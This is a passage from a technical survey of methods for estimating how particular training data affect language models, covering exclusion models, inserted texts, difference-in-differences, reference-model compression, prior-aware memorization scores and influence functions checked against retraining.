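Programming languages share much of their structure, so a model trained without Rust can learn most of what it needs from other languages. But many facts about a particular virus appear only in texts about that virus. This may explain why the biological knowledge was so much harder to restore, although the two experiments also differed in their tests, training text and method of resuming training.

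Restoring the data can also confirm that its absence caused the gap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) does this with models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The exclusion model had 3 billion weights and was trained without viral proteins. The researchers compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the exclusion model scored 0.116 below the main model. After both models trained further on a mixture of viral and other measurements, the gap was 0.063. On other proteins, it was 0.010.

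A third model was trained first on the filtered data and then on the withheld sequences. After the same further training, its score on viral proteins was within 0.001 of the main model's. A chance difference between two training runs would not explain why adding the withheld data closed the original gap almost completely.

### Inserting text instead of removing it

A researcher can avoid most filtering errors by adding the material to text that lacks it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used this design to study what language models memorize. They trained pairs of models, each pair with either 1 billion or 8 billion weights, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The "standard" model in each pair trained on ordinary web text and serves as the exclusion model. The "perturbed" model serves as the main model and trained on the same text with book passages, invented biographies,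 chats and test questions added.

The insertion worked as follows:

1. Remove every web document that matches a text to be inserted. This took out 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total.
2. Assign each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. (Smaller collections used fewer levels.)
3. Choose a training sequence and place the text between two of its documents.
4. Trim the sequence back to its original length without cutting the inserted text.

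The inserted text totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger one. The rest of the data and its order stayed almost the same.

Texts were assigned at random, and those that appear zero times come from the same sources as the others, so a researcher can also compare inserted and withheld texts within the perturbed model, without training another. One pair of models can be used to study thousands of texts, provided the texts do not affect each other much. Wei and colleagues tested this condition by training three more models, each with only one category of inserted text, and each performed like the full perturbed model on its own category.

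Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized much less of the inserted texts than models trained on 100 billion, even though both had seen each text the same number of times. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. In the larger collection, the inserted texts are five times rarer and further apart, so the model has more time to forget each one before it appears again. The 8-billion-weight models also needed fewer repetitions to memorize a text than the 1-billion-weight models.

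To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the model trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than the one trained on them throughout. Copies saved during training show that a model can learn a text early and then forget it if the text does not return. The image experiments showed the same pattern.

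Rathi and Radford found a much more lasting effect from early training on medicine than Wei and colleagues did in their study. When filtering began 40% of the way through training, the compute ratio was about ten times smaller than when it began at the start. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical articles in general, whereas Wei and colleagues tested memorization of particular texts. The vocabulary and broad facts of medicine may last because some of them keep appearing in later training text, while the wording of a single passage is easily lost.

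The measured effect of an inserted text also depends on the test. Four repetitions of a Wikipedia passage noticeably lowered the loss on it for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, but a test of exact reproduction showed no effect until sixteen. With sixteen copies of a biography, the same model could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt gave the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if the prompt gave only the person's name.

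Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande into the perturbed models' training data. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. The perturbed models did worse than the standard models on WinoGrande questions that neither had seen. They had learned particular answers, which did not help with similar questions and may have misled them. On most of the other tests, scores on unseen questions stayed about the same.

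### What each comparison holds constant

The three studies control for different things:

| | What the exclusion model lacks | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents that contain terms from a list | Architecture and number of tokens | Loss of other text, mostly through false positives, and slight repetition of the rest |
| Rathi and Radford | Documents or tokens that a classifier labels as medical | Architecture at each size | Loss of some non-medical text and, with token filtering, fewer tokens to learn from |
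| Wei and colleagues | Chosen texts that the main model sees a known number of times | Architecture, number of tokens, and nearly all other text and its order | Loss of a very small amount of ordinary text from the main model |

The model pairs in *Hubble* come closest to differing in only one respect, but they show only what a model learns from small amounts of inserted text. They can't show how much a model's abilities depend on medical text as a whole, because medical knowledge is spread across a vast number of documents that partly repeat and explain each other. Inserting all of those documents would again require someone to decide which ones count as medical.

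When a filter removes a whole subject, a third model could help separate the effect of losing that subject from the effect of losing unrelated documents. A more accurate classifier would identify the documents that the filter removed by mistake, and the third model would be trained on everything except those. If it did nearly as well as the main model on the subject's test, the missing subject would account for most of the exclusion difference. If it did nearly as badly as the exclusion model, most of the difference would come from the unrelated documents. A filter that removes eight unrelated documents for every relevant one would justify another pretraining run for this control.

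## Estimating the difference without training the second model

Few researchers can afford to pretrain another language model for every subject or document they want to study. The main model's score is easy to measure, so a cheaper method only has to estimate what the model would have scored without training on the data in question.

The simplest method assumes that a model trained without the task would have scored zero. Researchers often count a text as memorized if a model can reproduce the rest of it exactly from the first few tokens. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that this assumes the model could not have done so without training on the text. That is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but not for a short or predictable one. In *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), a model completed 74.4% of the test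 sequences exactly, although none had appeared word for word in its training data.

### Comparing trends within one run

Lesci and colleagues estimate the missing score from the same model's progress on other texts. They use difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, to compare how much the model improves on a batch of training texts with how much it improves on texts it never trains on.

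Write $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ for the average log-probability that the model saved after step $c$ gives to the texts in batch $g$, and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ for the same average on the held-out texts. The estimated effect of training on the batch is

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \bigl[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\bigr] - \bigl[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\bigr]$$

where $g-1$ is the step just before the model trains on the batch. Here is an example with invented log-probabilities per token:

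| | Just before the batch | At the end of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −3.10 | −2.70 | +0.40 |
| Held-out texts | −3.00 | −2.65 | +0.35 |

The estimate is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. These texts were harder to begin with, so comparing only the final scores would give −0.05 and make training on the batch look harmful.

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it by as much as it improved on the held-out texts. The two sets of texts don't have to be equally difficult. The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Lesci and colleagues prove that the method's estimate is unbiased if both assumptions hold, but their main experiments don't compare the estimate with retrained models.

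A test of the method used Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, saved every 1,000 steps. It compared 100 training sequences sampled from each block of 1,000 steps with 2,000 held-out sequences. All the models showed some memorization immediately after training on a block, and more when the learning rate was high. Much of it then faded, and what remained levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. Larger models retained more, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorization was strongest for the most recent blocks. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that memorization in the largest model could be predicted from results for a model with 410 million weights.

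These results describe one model, whereas counterfactual memorization is an average over many. However, they apply only to averages over a batch of texts, because the trend for a single text is too unpredictable.

The method is much less suitable for a whole task. It uses held-out data to estimate how scores would have changed without the task, so training on the task must not improve scores on those data. A single batch among 95,000 has almost no effect on other texts, but training on a whole task can substantially change scores on other data. If a researcher applied the method to the first image task in Hess and colleagues' stream and used the task outside the stream for comparison, the estimate would be only about 4 points, compared with an exclusion difference of 23.4. The method would subtract the roughly 19 points that the first task also added on the outside task.

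Held-out photographs of the same five classes would be an even worse comparison. A network that learns to recognize Salukis from its training images also gets better at recognizing them in new ones, so this improvement would cancel out. The estimate would then measure only how well the network had memorized individual photographs.

### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk still use an exclusion model, but they share it among ten experiments. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens and built all ten experiments into the training run, changing 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. One experiment added texts about invented entities to find out how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. Another added the answers to benchmark questions, and a third added school mathematics problems. Others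 tested memorization, hidden triggers and forgetting. The original OLMo-2-1B, trained without these changes, serves as the exclusion model for all ten.

This works only if the experiments don't affect each other. Write $Y_i^{S}$ for the result of experiment $i$ in a run that includes the set of experiments $S$. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

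for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two results have the same probability distribution. A researcher can then measure the effect of experiment $i$ by comparing the run that includes everything with the run that includes nothing.

Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, far too many to try. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead use a shorter test, which a researcher can run before the main training:

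1. Load a partly trained copy of the model.
2. Train it for a few more steps, with about 1% of the text replaced by the data from one experiment.
3. Measure the results of all the experiments, not just that one.
4. Repeat this for each experiment, and once more with all their data together.

To check that the test can detect interactions, the researchers first tried it on ordinary benchmarks, which they expected to affect each other. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Their own ten experiments showed no significant effect on one another, though the test was unsuitable for one of them, which involved reproducing text word for word.

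More direct evidence also suggests that combining the experiments did little harm. Five of them repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reached the same conclusions. On 10,000 benchmark questions that no experiment had touched, the modified model scored 55.2% and the original 55.5%.

The test could miss an interaction that builds up slowly, because it uses only a few steps of training. It also compares experiments only in pairs and all together, so effects that arise only when three or four particular experiments are combined might cancel out. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the approach for experiments in which a small change to the data has a large effect on the result. They warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large part of the data. Ten tasks on different breeds of dog would probably fail the test, and removing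 all medical text would be too large a change to combine safely with other experiments.

### A stronger model as the reference

Another option is to compare the main model with an existing model that predicts text well. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating memorization as compression. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so texts it predicts well have short codes.

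They want to count only what a model has retained about a particular text, and not general abilities such as arithmetic. They therefore calculate how many bits the model under study, $\hat{\theta}$, saves when the reference model, $\theta$, is already available. For each text, the code can use whichever model predicts it better:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = -\log_2 p_{\theta}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\hat{\theta}}(x),\, p_{\theta}(x)\} = \max\left\{0,\; \log_2 \frac{p_{\hat{\theta}}(x)}{p_{\theta}(x)}\right\}$$

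If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a text and the model under study needs 80, the model under study has memorized 20 bits of the text. If the model under study needs 110 bits, the measured memorization is zero.

This resembles the exclusion difference in bits, but the reference is not a matched exclusion model. In their experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a much larger collection that included the text in question, and in some comparisons it also had more weights.

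Memorization tends to look smaller if the reference model has memorized part of the text itself, or has general knowledge that the main model's other training data could not have supplied, because the calculation subtracts both. This effect appeared when Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of text. Measured against the strongest reference model, memorization rose and then fell, as the smaller models began to generalize but predicted the text less well than the reference. An exclusion model of the same size as the main model would not have had this advantage. Replacing negative values with zero makes memorization look larger, because random errors can then only raise the average.

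The paper's best-known result, that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, doesn't depend on a reference model of this kind. For this result, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits and the whole string 704. A model that hasn't trained on a random string can't predict it better than chance, so an exclusion model's score is known in advance.

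The amount memorized rose with the number of strings until it reached a limit. For a model with 6.9 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to the full content of about 36,000 strings. Morris and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best possible weights. The experiment measured how much a model can store, but not how much of that capacity an ordinary model uses for medicine or any other task.

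### The same model with different openings

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, need no second model at all. They split a training text into an opening $p$ and an ending $s$. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may do so only because that name is common. They check this by measuring how likely the model is to produce the same ending after $c$ random openings $q_1, \dots, q_c$ from the training data:

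$$\text{score} = \log P(s \mid p) - \log\left(\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)\right)$$

In counterfactual memorization, the second term would be the log-probability that an exclusion model gives to the ending after its real opening. The method assumes that the model's own predictions after unrelated openings approximate this missing value well.

That assumption can fail when other texts teach the same connection. A model that has never seen a particular sentence about the capital of Poland can still complete it with "Warsaw". But "Warsaw" is unlikely after a random opening, so the score would be high and the sentence would look memorized. Tiwari and colleagues partly allow for this by setting their threshold at the average ratio for stock phrases, such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon", but an unusual fact might still score above it.

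They compared the score with retraining on 50 passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, they trained a small GPT-2 model without it but kept any other passages with the same ending. The correlation between their score and counterfactual memorization was 0.71, or 0.65 when they compared only the rankings. They recommend using the score to rank texts, not to replace the exact value.

Part of this agreement is automatic, because both measures contain the main model's $\log P(s \mid p)$. The two measures would have a correlation of 0.5 if this term, the exclusion model's log-probability and the average over random openings had equal variances and equal pairwise correlations. A correlation of 0.71 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It would be more informative to check how well the average over random openings predicts the exclusion model's log-probability alone.

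Tiwari and colleagues then applied the method to models from the OPT and Llama families. In the largest models, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have counted as memorized failed their test. Even among sequences that a model could reproduce and that occurred only once in the training data, about 40% had endings that the method classed as common.

### Estimating the effect of removal from gradients

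The methods described so far estimate the missing score from other texts, other models or other prompts. Influence functions estimate it from how the trained model responds to small changes in its training data.

Give every training example a weight, which is 1 if the model trains on it and 0 if it doesn't. The model's final score on a test is then a function $f$ of all these weights. Finding its value for a different dataset would require retraining, but the slope $\partial f/\partial w_i$ at the full dataset describes what would happen if example $i$ counted slightly less. Influence functions assume that the score continues along this slope until the weight reaches zero. For a set $R$ of removed examples, the estimated exclusion difference is

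$$f(\text{all data}) - f(\text{all data except } R) \approx \sum_{i \in R} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

This is a first-order estimate, because it uses only the slope and ignores how the slope changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that calculating the slopes once is enough to predict the result of removing any subset.

The estimate is usually worse for a whole task than for a single example. Suppose nine documents state the same fact, and a model's loss on a question about that fact is $1/(1+W)$, where $W$ is the number of these documents it trains on. With all nine, the loss is 0.1 and each document's slope has magnitude 0.01.

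| Documents removed | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.090 | 0.900 |

The estimate is nearly right for one document but ten times too small for all nine, because the documents are redundant, like tasks A and B in the earlier example.

Even for one example, the slope is hard to calculate. The usual formula for how much the loss on a test $z'$ would rise if the model had not trained on example $z$ is

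$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The gradients $\nabla L$ describe how the loss on each example changes with the network's weights. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights.

The formula assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Lesci and colleagues note that language models typically meet none of these conditions. A large model's Hessian is also too big to invert, so researchers use approximations such as K-FAC, which treats the Hessian as a combination of much smaller matrices.

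For these reasons, Dai and colleagues interpret an influence score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of the result of retraining without it. They used such scores to choose which sentences to remove in their grammar experiments, and the retraining results show that the scores can help find helpful sentences even if they don't predict the exact loss.

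*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the slope without this formula, by applying the chain rule backwards through every step of training. This gives the exact slope for that training run. The method also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the prediction is for one particular model. To estimate the average effect of removing data, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation with several seeds.

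### Checks against retraining

Researchers usually test these estimates by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining the model on the rest. They then measure how well the predicted ranking of the results matches the real one. This rank correlation, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes such a test with 100 subsets, each containing half of the training text. A high score shows that the order is right, but the predicted effects could still all be much too small.

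Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of 1% of the training data. Their method scored 0.96 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned a language model with about 2 billion weights, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Their predicted losses were also close in size to the actual losses.

But removing a random 1% of the data is very different from removing a task. In CIFAR-10, it takes away about 50 of the 5,000 images in each class, and the network can learn nearly everything it would have learned from them from the remaining images. Leaving out one class removes ten times as many images and everything the network could have learned about the class from them.

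Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested the method on small language models that they trained from scratch on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families, each with its own format: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and computer code. The test consisted of 200 problems with an addition followed by a multiplication, a combination the models never saw during training.

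The calculation failed for a complete training run of 30,518 steps. The running gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, or by a factor of more than $10^{52}$ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores became too large to represent. Limiting the gradient's size prevented this, but the scores then predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance (0.22 and 0.17 in two runs).

Predictions for short stretches of training were much more accurate. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues considered only 100 steps at a time in their larger model, the score was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three of them. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 over a 400-step stretch, although the batches were also smaller. Rankings of individual pieces of text were almost uncorrelated between runs that differed in seed, batch size or training method.

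They also removed each family completely, which is close to building a branched exclusion model for a task. Starting from a saved copy that solved 17 of the 200 problems, they continued training without one family. For comparison, they removed the same amount of randomly chosen text. These are the average results over three seeds:

| Text removed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random text | 148 |
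| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 143.7 |

The worked examples were indispensable, yet their average influence score was close to zero. Many had a strong helpful effect and many others had an equally strong harmful one, so anyone adding up the scores would have concluded that the family hardly mattered. The comparison isn't exact, because the scores covered 100 steps while the removal lasted for eight passes through the data. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

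A different summary of the scores was more informative. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues measured how often each family appeared among the most influential 5% of texts. Ranking the four families by this frequency gave the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them. With only four families, a perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 24, so the result is promising but doesn't yet show that the method is reliable.

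In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used exclusion models to test whether influence functions find the right data. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical construction or supported a fact. They kept only the test questions that the main model got right and the exclusion model got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference on those questions. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question came from the removed set.

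The best results ranged from 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, no result exceeded 35% in one text collection or 26% in another. A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts, most of the influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France.

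This test shows whether a method can find the data responsible for an answer, but not whether it can predict the size of the exclusion difference. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one seed for each dataset, so the two models' answers to some questions may have differed by chance.

### The methods compared

| Method | Assumption that replaces the exclusion model | Cost | Unit of data | Checked against real exclusion models? |
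|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences (Lesci and colleagues) | Without training on the batch, its scores would have changed as much as those of held-out text | Scoring sample texts with saved copies of one model | Batch of texts | Not in the main experiments; a proof covers the case where the assumptions hold |
| Many experiments in one run (Bordt and Pawelczyk) | The experiments don't affect each other | One modified training run, one shared exclusion model and some short test runs | Small set of inserted or changed texts | Partly: five experiments reproduced findings from separate runs |
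| Stronger reference model (Morris and colleagues) | The reference model predicts whatever is general knowledge and nothing more | Scoring texts with two models, if a suitable reference exists | Single text, or a dataset by adding up its texts | No, but for random strings the missing score is known exactly |
| Prior-aware measure (Tiwari and colleagues) | Unrelated openings show how likely the ending would be without training on the text | Thousands of prompts for each ending, with no training | Opening and ending of one text | Yes, on 50 passages: correlation 0.71 |
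| Influence functions with an approximate Hessian | The training loss is bowl-shaped, training has reached the bottom, and effects add up | Gradients for every training example considered | Single example | Partly: they often find the removed text, but less reliably for facts |
| Exact slope through training (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Effects continue in a straight line and add up | A backward calculation through all training steps for each test | Single example or small random subset | Yes: accurate for random 1% removals and short stretches, near chance for one long pretraining run |
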